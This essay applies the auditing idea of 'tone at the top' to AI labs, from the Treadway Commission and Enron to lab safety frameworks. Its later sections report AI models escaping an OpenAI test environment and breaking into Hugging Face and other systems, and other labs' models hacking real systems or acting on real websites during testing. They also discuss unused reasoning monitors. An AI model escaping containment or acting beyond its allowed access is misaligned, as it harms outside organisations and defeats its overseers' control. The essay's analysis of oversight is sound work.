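# Tone at the Top: Leaders' Attitudes and the Safety Culture of AI Labs

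## What "tone at the top" means and where the idea comes from

"Tone at the top" is the idea from auditing that the attitude an organization's most senior people convey toward ethics and risk sets how the whole organization treats both. People apply it to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They do so because most of a lab's safety work happens out of public view, while its leaders speak and act in public.

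### The Treadway Commission

The maxim took its standard form in the report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), usually called the Treadway Commission. Its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., had been a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US securities markets. Five professional bodies sponsored and paid for the work: the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the American Accounting Association, the Financial Executives Institute, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Accountants. The commission's six members spent two years studying why companies publish misleading accounts. In October 1987 they issued 49 recommendations, starting with the people who run companies because earlier efforts had concentrated on outside auditors.

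The Commission considered the tone set by top management "the most important factor contributing to the integrity of the financial reporting process". It warned that a lax tone makes fraud more likely even at a company with an impressive set of written rules. The commissioners based this ranking on their judgment of enforcement cases, commissioned research and interviews with regulators and executives. They conceded that they could not measure how often such fraud happens.

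The reasoning behind the ranking is easier to assess. Ordinary accounting controls, such as clerical checks and reconciliations, mostly govern routine transactions that lower-level employees handle. Senior managers can override those controls, as they repeatedly had in the SEC cases the Commission reviewed, and they make the large estimates, such as how many loans will go bad, that fall outside the routine checks. The Commission gave an example of how a company can slide gradually into fraud. A chief executive under pressure to keep sales rising has the shipping department work longer hours before the quarter ends. Then he delays recording returned goods and tells the sales staff to "make the sales stick". Finally he books revenue on goods he shipped to a customer without authorization. The longer hours are legal, but each later step requires a little more of the staff who carry it out, so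 how far the fraud goes depends a good deal on what they believe the boss wants.

The Commission therefore advises top management to set the tone first and then to strengthen the parts of the company that keep and check its accounts, all of which depend on that tone. These are the accounting department, the internal auditors (employees who check the company's own records and controls) and the audit committee (board members who oversee financial reporting).

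For setting the tone, the Commission proposed three steps:

1. Identify what could lead to false accounts, including pressures peculiar to the company.
2. Assess how much risk those factors create.
3. Design controls that give reasonable assurance of preventing or detecting fraud.

The tone at the top reaches employees directly through a written code of conduct, which the Commission called a "tangible embodiment" of that tone. It wanted companies to enforce the code, with discipline up to dismissal and no exemption for anyone, and audit committees to review the enforcement every year. Companies were also to give employees a channel for complaints, perhaps an ombudsman, and protect those who used it from reprisal. The commissioners thought that without this protection, codes would lose their effect and legislators would face calls to step in.

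They also thought that a code's effectiveness depends most on the attitude and behavior of the top officers and directors. The code is supposed to express the tone at the top, but it also depends on that tone to work, so you can't learn much about a company's leaders from an excellent code alone.

### COSO, Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditors' rules

The Commission asked its five sponsors to write joint guidance on internal control, which they did as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, or COSO. Their 1992 framework adopted the phrase. *Tone at the top*, Horton's column on corporate governance, quotes its key sentence, that more than any other individual "the chief executive sets the tone at the top". In its 2013 revision, COSO widened the group to include the board and senior management, who establish the tone, and managers at all levels, who show it "through their directives, actions,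 and behavior". COSO put a commitment to integrity and ethical values first among five principles for a sound control environment, the auditors' term for the conditions in which a company's checks operate. The other four concern a board independent of management, clear reporting lines, competent staff and personal accountability.

Between the two editions came Enron. The energy company, then the seventh largest public corporation in the United States, declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, and the following July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It is a common remark that the Act "emphasized" tone at the top. The phrase does not occur in sections 301 to 305, the core of its title on corporate responsibility. What the U.S. Congress did there was to impose duties on particular people:

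- Audit committees must consist of independent directors, and they must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise doubts about the accounting.
- The chief executive and the finance chief must certify every annual and quarterly report. They must also state that they have evaluated the company's internal controls within the previous 90 days, and disclose to the auditors any fraud, however small, that involves management.
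- No officer or director may coerce or mislead the company's auditor.
- If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and the finance chief must repay bonuses and share profits from the 12 months after the false figures came out.

Later sections of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* cover management's assessment of internal controls (section 404) and a code of ethics for senior financial officers (section 406). The independent committees and the complaint channel are close to what the Treadway Commission had wanted 15 years earlier. Congress regulated signatures, pay and complaints, which a court can examine, but did not require executives to care about honest accounts.

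Auditors have to look at attitudes. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for audits of public companies. Its first standard on auditing internal control, which the SEC published in 2004, lists "tone at the top" among company-wide controls. To find out about tone in practice, it suggests that auditors following a transaction through the company ask staff whether anyone has ever told them to override a control, and what happened next.

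The control environment paragraph in the PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201*, keeps the idea but doesn't use the phrase. Auditors must evaluate that environment and, as part of this, should assess whether "sound integrity and ethical values, particularly of top management, are developed and understood". Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, they make the same assessment when they audit only the financial statements, and they should also read the executives' employment and pay contracts. The SEC has since made the underlying claim more cautiously than the commissioners of 1987 did. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, it says that tone and internal controls "appear to be key factors" in worsening or easing the pressures that lead to fraud.

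### Stated tone, enacted tone and the case of Enron

COSO noted in its 2013 text that some organizations publish honorable standards that their managers do not live by, and that these managers set a different tone from the expected one. *Stated tone* is what leaders say they value in speeches, policies and published commitments. *Enacted tone* is what their decisions show they value, including where they put money and staff, whom they promote, what they are willing to delay, and how they treat people who object.

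Both contribute to a company's control environment and its safety culture. The *control environment* includes management's attitude, the company's structure and its lines of authority. *Safety culture* means the shared habits and expectations that determine how everyone in an organization, not only its leaders, handles danger. In finance it is usually called risk culture. The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. In 1991 the panel defined it, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and in individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority.

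Enron shows how much leaders' conduct can differ from a company's written code. *Tone at the Top, History and COSO*, by Wilson and Stacey, notes that the company had "a model code of ethics". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) records how the company made exceptions to it. The code barred employees from profiting personally from a business that dealt with Enron, unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm the company. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, wanted to set up and run private investment funds that would do business with Enron, which would put him on both sides of the deals. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, approved exceptions, which the board ratified in June 1999, October 1999 and October 2000. The first ratification came in a one-hour telephone meeting that also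 covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The funds went on to make hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

Two Enron directors, Herbert Winokur and Robert Jaedicke, told the subcommittee that the board had not waived the code but "applied" it. They were partly right, because the code allowed exceptions and Lay did not need the board's consent to grant them. But all three presentations to the directors explicitly asked for a waiver, and the first proposed no controls on Fastow's dealings. The July 2000 edition of the code, which dates from between the second and third waivers, still contained the prohibition. Someone who read only the code would have found nothing wrong with the stated tone, even though the board's enacted tone was to set the rule aside whenever the finance chief needed it to.

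The other two terms describe different facts about the same company. The control environment was weak in that the directors had no practice of meeting without management present and left the day-to-day policing of the funds to Fastow's colleagues. The risk culture was visible among employees lower down. Two of Fastow's subordinates, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, joined him as principals of the second fund, and neither had obtained a waiver. The employee who warned Lay about the accounting in August 2001 first did so in an anonymous letter. The subordinates may have learned from their boss, but we cannot tell from a single company, because a finance chief who bends rules may also hire people who were already inclined to.

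### The argument

When people judge an AI lab by its leaders, they rely on an argument with two premises:

- Premise 1: Leaders' attitudes change how staff behave.
- Premise 2: Outsiders can tell what those attitudes are.
- Conclusion: Outsiders can judge a lab's safety culture from its leaders.

The Treadway Commission's advice to managers needed only Premise 1, because managers presumably know their own attitudes. Auditors need something like Premise 2, but they have access to contracts, records and staff. A journalist or legislator looking at an AI lab has much less evidence: speeches, visible decisions, the lab's safety framework (its published policy for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models) and occasional resignations among its safety staff (employees who work mainly on finding, measuring or reducing those risks). The conclusion could therefore be false even if Premise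 1 is true. It also depends on how strongly leaders' attitudes affect staff. If those attitudes account for only a small part of how staff behave, even a perfect reading of the leaders reveals little about the culture.

Wilson and Stacey firmly believe that tone is important, but concede that it is "not easy for an outsider to observe". One of their examples is the car-rental company Hertz, which told investors in a filing restating its accounts that its former senior management had set "an inconsistent and sometimes inappropriate tone at the top". Hertz also blamed its former chief executive's style and temperament for a high-pressure workplace. Investors could read this after the damage was done because Hertz had investigated itself and published the result.

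The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of such evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that Enron's leaders were careless about conflicts of interest. Careful and careless companies alike write ethics codes, so the code had a ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence either way. The waivers may have been stronger evidence. Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, told the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he would have voted against such a proposal, and would have resigned the next day if his board had adopted it. If careful directors generally react like that, the waivers were far more probable under careless leaders, and their ratio was well above 1. But the board granted them in private, and the press began to report on Fastow's funds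 and what he had earned from them only in mid-October 2001, about seven weeks before the bankruptcy.

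## Whether leaders' attitudes change how staff behave

### The fraud cases

The original evidence for Premise 1 came from accounting fraud. Staff of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting reviewed 119 cases that the SEC had brought against public companies, or people connected with them, between July 1981 and August 1986. The SEC cited a chief executive, president or finance chief in 66 percent of the cases and people outside management in 5 percent. In the other 29 percent, the staff could not tell who had taken part.

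COSO then paid for a follow-up. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson, 1999) examined a random sample of 204 companies from the nearly 300 that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud in cases published between 1987 and 1997. Among the 195 companies where the roles of the people named by the SEC were known, the SEC had named the chief executive at 141 (72 percent) and lower-level staff at 10 percent. COSO's chairman, John Flaherty, wrote in his covering letter that the results "highlight the need for an effective control environment, or 'tone at the top'".

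This doesn't follow, because the figures show that chief executives commit fraud, whereas Premise 1 is about whether their attitude spreads to other people. Most of the companies were also very small. Median assets were about $16 million where Beasley and colleagues could find accounts from before the fraud, and the founder or original chief executive was still in charge at 45 percent of the companies with data on this. Someone who runs a company that small may be able to falsify its accounts with very little help, whatever their staff think of them. Beasley and colleagues also warn that the SEC may go after top executives more often than their subordinates, and most of the people it named admitted no guilt.

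A further problem is that every company in both samples was a fraud case. If 90 percent of fraudulent companies had a chief executive who pushed hard for good numbers, but 90 percent of honest companies did too, the pushing would not be evidence of fraud. Later researchers added honest companies. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2000) compared the 1987–1997 cases with industry benchmarks and found that the fraudulent companies had less internal audit support in all three industries it covered. In technology and health care, their audit committees also met less often. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2010), Beasley, Carcello and colleagues compared 347 newer cases with similar companies without fraud. They found few differences between the boards, and some of those were the opposite of what one would expect.

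These comparisons concern committees and auditors, so they do not test leaders' attitudes. The 2010 study has a passage headed "Management's Tone at the Top", but it opens with another count of the executives the SEC had named, in which the chief executive's share was again 72 percent.

### Leaders chosen at random

Selection would be a problem even in a good comparison of real companies. Enron's finance chief, discussed earlier, may have hired people like himself, and boards also choose chief executives who suit the company.

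Giovanna d'Adda, Donja Darai, Nicola Pavanini and Roberto Weber (2017), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, avoided this problem by setting up miniature firms in a laboratory and choosing the leaders at random. Each firm had four people and ran for ten periods. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, and higher reports brought the firm more money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but the researchers could estimate how much a group lied from how far its average report rose above 3.5, the expected average for a fair die. In the main experiment the firms competed, and inflated reports helped the firm that made them but imposed a cost on all the firms. Leaders could influence their workers through statements to the group and through bonuses, and the researchers varied which of these a leader had.

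Both affected how honestly people reported. Leaders were assigned at random, so neither hiring nor a board's preferences in executives can explain the effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment without competition between firms, the leaders' influence was weaker. People may be more willing to follow a leader into dishonesty when they are competing with a rival, which is one reason the result is relevant to AI labs.

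The researchers describe the worker's choice with a simple model. A worker who adds *r* points to the true roll gets an expected payment, E[π(r, L_I)], and bears a psychological cost, c(r, L_S), such as guilt or discomfort. L_I stands for the incentives the leader sets and L_S for what the leader says. The worker picks the *r* that makes

E[π(r, L_I)] − c(r, L_S)

as large as possible. A bonus raises the first term. A statement acts on the second: "everyone rounds up" makes lying easier to live with, and an appeal to honesty makes it harder.

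An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. A worker rolls a 2, so she can add up to 4 points. Each added point is worth $1 to her in expected pay, and adding *r* points causes her discomfort worth 0.50 × r² dollars. She adds one point, which leaves her 50 cents ahead, because the $2 she would gain from adding two would be cancelled by $2 of discomfort. The table shows her best choice when the leader changes the pay, the discomfort or both.

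| What the leader does | Pay per added point | Discomfort | Points she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 | 0.50 × r² | 1 |
| Pays a bonus for high reports | $2 | 0.50 × r² | 2 |
| Encourages high reports | $1 | 0.25 × r² | 2 |
| Encourages them and pays the bonus | $2 | 0.25 × r² | 4 |
| Appeals for honesty | $1 | 1.50 × r² | 0 |
| Appeals for honesty but pays the bonus | $2 | 1.50 × r² | 1 |

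In the last row, the worker lies exactly as much as she would with no leader, even though the leader has appealed for honesty. The appeal had an effect, since she would have added two points without it, but the bonus cancelled that effect. The appeal and the bonus correspond roughly to stated and enacted tone. The two are more separate in the model than in real workplaces, where staff also read a bonus plan as a message about what the boss wants.

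The experiment is good evidence that leaders can change how honest people are, but not of how much they do so in a large organization. Participants were together for ten periods and had no careers at stake. A chief executive has years to influence staff and can promote or dismiss them, which should make the effect larger. But he reaches most of them through several layers of managers, who may have attitudes of their own, and his staff may belong to professions with standards that the experiment's firms lacked.

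### Codes of conduct

*What's wrong with the treadway commission report?* (Brief, Dukerich and colleagues, 1996) tested the Treadway commissioners' expectation that written codes of conduct would help prevent fraudulent reporting. In three studies, executives and controllers (the managers who run a company's accounting) responded to hypothetical situations that involved fraudulent reporting. Misreporting was common, and neither codes of conduct nor personal values had a significant effect, separately or in combination.

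The finding about personal values also weakens the selection explanation. If managers with different values misreport at about the same rate, a boss can't do much to raise or lower fraud by hiring people with the values he likes. I would not put much weight on this, because the situations were hypothetical and failing to detect an effect doesn't show there is none.

Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, describes the evidence on ethics codes as mixed and notes that some critics think codes can even encourage crime. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, argues that a code's existence matters less on its own than in combination with other factors, such as its content. This doesn't count against Premise 1 itself, since a company can have a code that its leaders don't care about, as Enron did.

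### What employees think of their managers

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, compared companies' stated values with their employees' opinions. They first collected the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, advertised on their websites in 2011. Seventy percent advertised integrity or something close to it. Advertising integrity had no detectable connection with profitability, stock market valuation or how often investors brought class actions. Customers were somewhat more satisfied with companies that advertised it, perhaps because customers are the intended readers.

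The employees' opinions came from surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Between 2007 and 2011, more than 400,000 full-time employees of 679 companies rated statements from 1 (almost always untrue) to 5 (almost always true). One statement was about whether managers did business honestly and ethically. Ratings of another, "Management's actions match its words", roughly measure whether stated and enacted tone agree.

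Among the listed companies, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's Q (a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets) and 0.09 in profitability. These are small effects. If both measures followed a bell curve, that rise in integrity would go with a move from the 50th percentile to about the 58th on Tobin's Q and the 54th on profitability.

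Guiso and colleagues suggest how integrity at the top might produce this. Much of what a company wants from its staff, such as taking trouble over a customer, is too vague to write into a contract. Colleagues can still notice when someone skimps and make life unpleasant for them, but only if most people share the norm, including those at the top. Managers who keep their word therefore help maintain the norm among everyone else. The data do not test this directly, since they record company performance rather than staff behaviour.

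The survey answers may reflect a halo effect, in which a general feeling about an employer colors every answer. For example, well-paid employees may rate their managers as honest and their colleagues as friendly because they are happy with their pay. The observed integrity score is then x = x* + h, where x* is what employees really think about integrity and h is the halo. If h is correlated with profits, integrity will seem to be correlated with profits even when x* is not. The study therefore added a second answer, z = z* + h, which should contain the same halo but have nothing to do with integrity. It tried this with responses to two statements, "This is a physically safe place to work" and "I can be myself around here".

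The results depend heavily on which statement is used as the control. The figure for Tobin's Q is 0.19 with the statement about physical safety and 0.47 with "I can be myself". The link with profitability is statistically significant only with "I can be myself". The number of applicants per job falls with perceived integrity under one control and rises under the other. Both controls are also imperfect. Answers about physical safety partly reflect real differences in safety, which makes them a noisy measure of mood, so some of the halo effect probably remains. And if honest managers also run safer workplaces, controlling for physical safety removes part of the influence that Premise 1 is about.

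In *The Romance of Leadership*, James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich (1985) argued that people overestimate how much leaders affect an organization's results. In their experiments, readers of short accounts of a company gave its leader more weight as a cause when performance was extreme, whether good or bad. Employees of a thriving company might likewise credit their managers and conclude that they must have integrity. Asking employees about the safety of the building will not correct for this, because they don't credit the building with the company's success. The objection doesn't apply to the die-rolling experiment, because nobody in it had to judge what the leader had caused.

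Guiso and his coauthors say that their correlations do not prove causation, and that only a field experiment could do so convincingly. Profits, for instance, may make it easier for managers to keep promises. Their comparison of listed and private companies has a similar weakness. Perceived integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower at listed companies than at similar private ones, which could mean that pressure from shareholders lowers it, or that the companies that go public were already different. Only two companies in the data were surveyed both before and after they listed, and perceived integrity fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

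### Safety and the structural objection

Research on workplace safety deals more directly with what staff do. In *Safety Leadership*, Sharon Clarke (2013) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. She distinguished leaders who inspire people and set an example from leaders who monitor work, correct mistakes and reward good performance. Inspiring leadership was associated mainly with voluntary effort, such as raising safety concerns or helping colleagues. Monitoring was associated with both voluntary effort and following safety rules. For both styles, employees' sense of how much priority safety had in their workplace accounted for part of the association.

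We would expect this if Premise 1 were true, but much of the research concerns immediate supervisors, who are far from the top of a large company. It also relies heavily on questionnaires in which the same workers rate their boss and report their own behavior, so a halo effect could account for some of the agreement.

Another worry is that leaders may get blamed for behavior that an organization's structure produces. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) makes this case using the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, and the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan found that they had largely followed NASA's own procedures. On the eve of the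 launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters objected to flying in such cold weather, but the officials with the final say never heard about it. It is hard to find any point at which senior leaders told staff to do something wrong.

But Vaughan traces the pressure to launch to schedule and budget decisions by NASA's leaders, Congress and the White House, some of them made years earlier. Structure is partly the result of earlier leaders' decisions, and it can keep shaping behavior after those leaders have changed their attitudes or been replaced.

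The fraud cases can be read in a similar way. The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting listed unrealistic budgets from headquarters, bonuses tied to short-term results and weak controls among the causes of fraud, and 44 percent of its cases came from industries in or near a decline. But adequate controls did not always prevent fraud. The SEC alleged a breakdown of internal controls in 45 percent of the cases, and many of those companies had adequate controls that management had overridden. Leaders can undo a good structure faster than they can make up for a bad one with words. For example, a new chief executive who preaches honesty but keeps the old bonus plan belongs in the last row of the table.

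## What AI lab leaders say about safety and what they do

Leaders who shape their staff's behavior can still be hard to read from outside. The easiest evidence to get is what they have published.

### Safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). On one criterion, "tone from the top", Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 got 50 percent, while Meta and Google DeepMind got 10 percent. A score of 50 percent means that a company covers the subject in reasonable detail but leaves important gaps, and 10 percent means that it barely mentions the subject. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

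The scorers read only the frameworks and took them at face value. xAI earned its 50 percent by warning about misuse and loss of control and by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. Google DeepMind described its framework as a complement to Google's existing practices and committed its leaders to very little.

xAI scored lower than Google DeepMind on what the companies promise to do, although tone would suggest that xAI was the more careful of the two. For reducing risk through security, safeguards and monitoring, xAI got 5 percent, the lowest of the 12 companies, and Google DeepMind got 27 percent, the fourth highest. xAI also got 0 percent both for protecting its models against theft and for reporting risks to senior management.

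xAI's record also fits badly with its tone. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them. A draft of its framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks. The final version, which xAI published that August, no longer had them. xAI had also replaced "would" with "may" in many of its promises. In February it was going to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and by August it only might.

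Safety staffing would be another useful check on what leaders say, but outsiders have only rough estimates. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That estimate covers the whole industry, so it can't be used to tell which labs are careful.

SaferAI's criteria for risk culture are more informative because they concern promises that employees could see the company break. NVIDIA scored highest on everyday risk awareness, at 75 percent, for commitments such as regular safety drills. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic scored 90 percent on speaking up for promising staff an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer who normally receives them. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it had a whistleblower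 policy but did not commit to protecting people who used it.

Labs can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and one measure in the Code is to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs of such a culture include leaders who set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the lab's safety framework clearly to staff. Other signs are that staff can challenge decisions about risk and that they say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Leaders can show the first sign just by giving a speech, so the survey answers would be much better evidence. Guiso and colleagues similarly learned more from employees' ratings of their managers than from the values on companies' websites.

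### Public statements

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be disastrous. The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, documents both appearances.

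This is a large change of position, but what it reveals about Altman's attitude to safety is unclear. He may care less about the risks than he did, or he may have said what suited the company on each occasion. Or he may have decided that licensing would slow American companies down without making anyone safer, which the head of a careful lab could also believe.

In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, summarized by Tech Brew, Altman said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Praise for safety, like Enron's ethics code, is almost no evidence either way. Lukewarm remarks like Altman's may be more revealing, because they are rarer and a leader who put safety first would be less likely to make them. But he may have meant only that he disagrees with a particular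 group of researchers about which dangers matter.

### Decisions that cost something

Spending money or time on safety is usually better evidence of a leader's concern than giving a speech, because a leader who doesn't care has a reason not to spend them. OpenAI seemed to do this in mid-2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to its new Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Lawfare called this "not a trivial commitment" for a company that spends more on computing power than on anything else.

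According to the New Yorker, the team got 1 to 2 percent of the computing power, at most a tenth of the promised share, and on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured when it made the pledge, spread over four years, so a low figure in the first year could have risen later. But it dissolved the team in May 2024, within days of the resignations of the team's two leaders. The pledge looked like enacted tone because it involved an expensive resource, but it was only stated tone until OpenAI handed over the computing power.

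Anthropic's revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is harder to interpret. The company used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues quoted that description to explain Anthropic's 50 percent score for tone. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. The previous version already contained a milder form of this argument. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had built equally dangerous models without them, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

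Leaders who cared about safety and believed the argument would have made this change, but so would leaders who wanted to get rid of an inconvenient promise. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic at least explained itself at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. But both kinds of leader would want to publish a good explanation.

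The labs did make some sacrifices for safety in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that being monitored. It delayed the release of its Astra model, and in September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

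Leaders who didn't care about safety would be unlikely to do these things unprompted. But both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI did so during a public scandal and with a stock listing ahead, when not changing course might have hurt it more. A delay that a lab chose before any accident would be stronger evidence that its leaders care about safety, but outsiders seldom hear about such delays.

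OpenAI's pause was also partial. The framework that SaferAI assessed committed OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reached the most dangerous level of capability. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cyberattacks, but some Astra training continued under stricter security. This did not clearly break the commitment, because OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached that level.

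### The Hugging Face incident

The scandal began in July 2026, when AI models escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they thought nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the emails, and Business Standard ran its story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

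*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports complaints that went back further. Five people said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They mostly worried that outsiders could steal OpenAI's technology, so this is evidence about the company's attitude to security in general and not about the tests.

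OpenAI denies that it neglected any of this. One spokesperson told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, and another told the New York Times that it takes every safety concern seriously. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided questions about the incident at a press event in July, saying the company was still investigating.

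The leaders' attitude, competition, and the technical difficulty of containing such models could each help explain the incident. Technical difficulty must be part of the explanation. The models exploited previously unknown security flaws, and Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their own models hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Even a lab with very conscientious leaders might have had a model escape.

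OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company already had automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. Technical difficulty therefore does not explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed other safeguards to see what the models could do, but monitoring would not have interfered with that, because a monitor can raise an alarm without restraining the model. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The version it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

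People also missed warning signs. In late May an internal team saw models accessing the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. They may have known that their bosses wanted the tests finished, or they may have misjudged the alert. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen in May, and the tests resumed. This is a bit like the Challenger case, in which the engineers' objections never reached the officials with the final say.

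Competition helps explain why the schedule mattered so much. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries. But DePue's "can't" is too strong, because OpenAI slowed down in August and still released Astra afterwards. Its leaders therefore had some room to slow down before the incident, and their priorities determined how they used it. Most likely, the models got out because of technical difficulty and were left unwatched because leaders, under pressure from rivals, prioritized the schedule.

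The two employees' emails are probably weak evidence that leaders are careless, because after an accident reporters look for a warning that leaders ignored rather than picking one at random. Suppose that careful leaders ignore 5 percent of the warnings they get from staff and careless leaders ignore 50 percent. If someone picks one warning at random and finds that the leaders ignored it, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of carelessness. But if staff send 100 warnings a year, the probability that even careful leaders ignore at least one is more than 99 percent, so finding an ignored warning by searching for one is almost no evidence of carelessness.

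The OpenAI emails are better evidence than that, because they concerned the monitoring gap that later mattered and because the executives gave the release date as their reason. But some favorable testimony comes from people with little reason to flatter the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026, and they dispute its reasons. Yet they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

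Outsiders also cannot easily tell whose tone they should study. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, reports that, according to OpenAI employees, Brockman and the head of security, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman is not deeply involved. If so, years of attention to Altman's speeches would have taught outsiders little about how OpenAI ran its tests.

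OpenAI's safety record since the incident is mixed. It now requires monitoring whenever models at or above a certain level of capability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records and publish their own report, which a company concerned mainly with its image would probably have avoided. But in July it had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for its safety framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock listing.

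### Checks on the chief executive

What AI lab executives really think matters more because their labs don't face checks as strong as those on airlines. Inspectors can ground an airline's planes, so passengers don't need to know whether its chief executive cares about them. If AI labs had checks that strong, safety would depend much less on their leaders' characters, and outsiders could examine the checks instead of trying to work out what the leaders think.

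The labs have mostly not documented such checks. SaferAI's median score for having an executive risk officer is 0 percent. Only Anthropic describes such a post in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models, but someone who helps make those decisions may not be well placed to challenge them. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, also got 0 percent for internal audit. They may have auditors their frameworks don't mention, but outsiders can't rely on auditors they don't know about.

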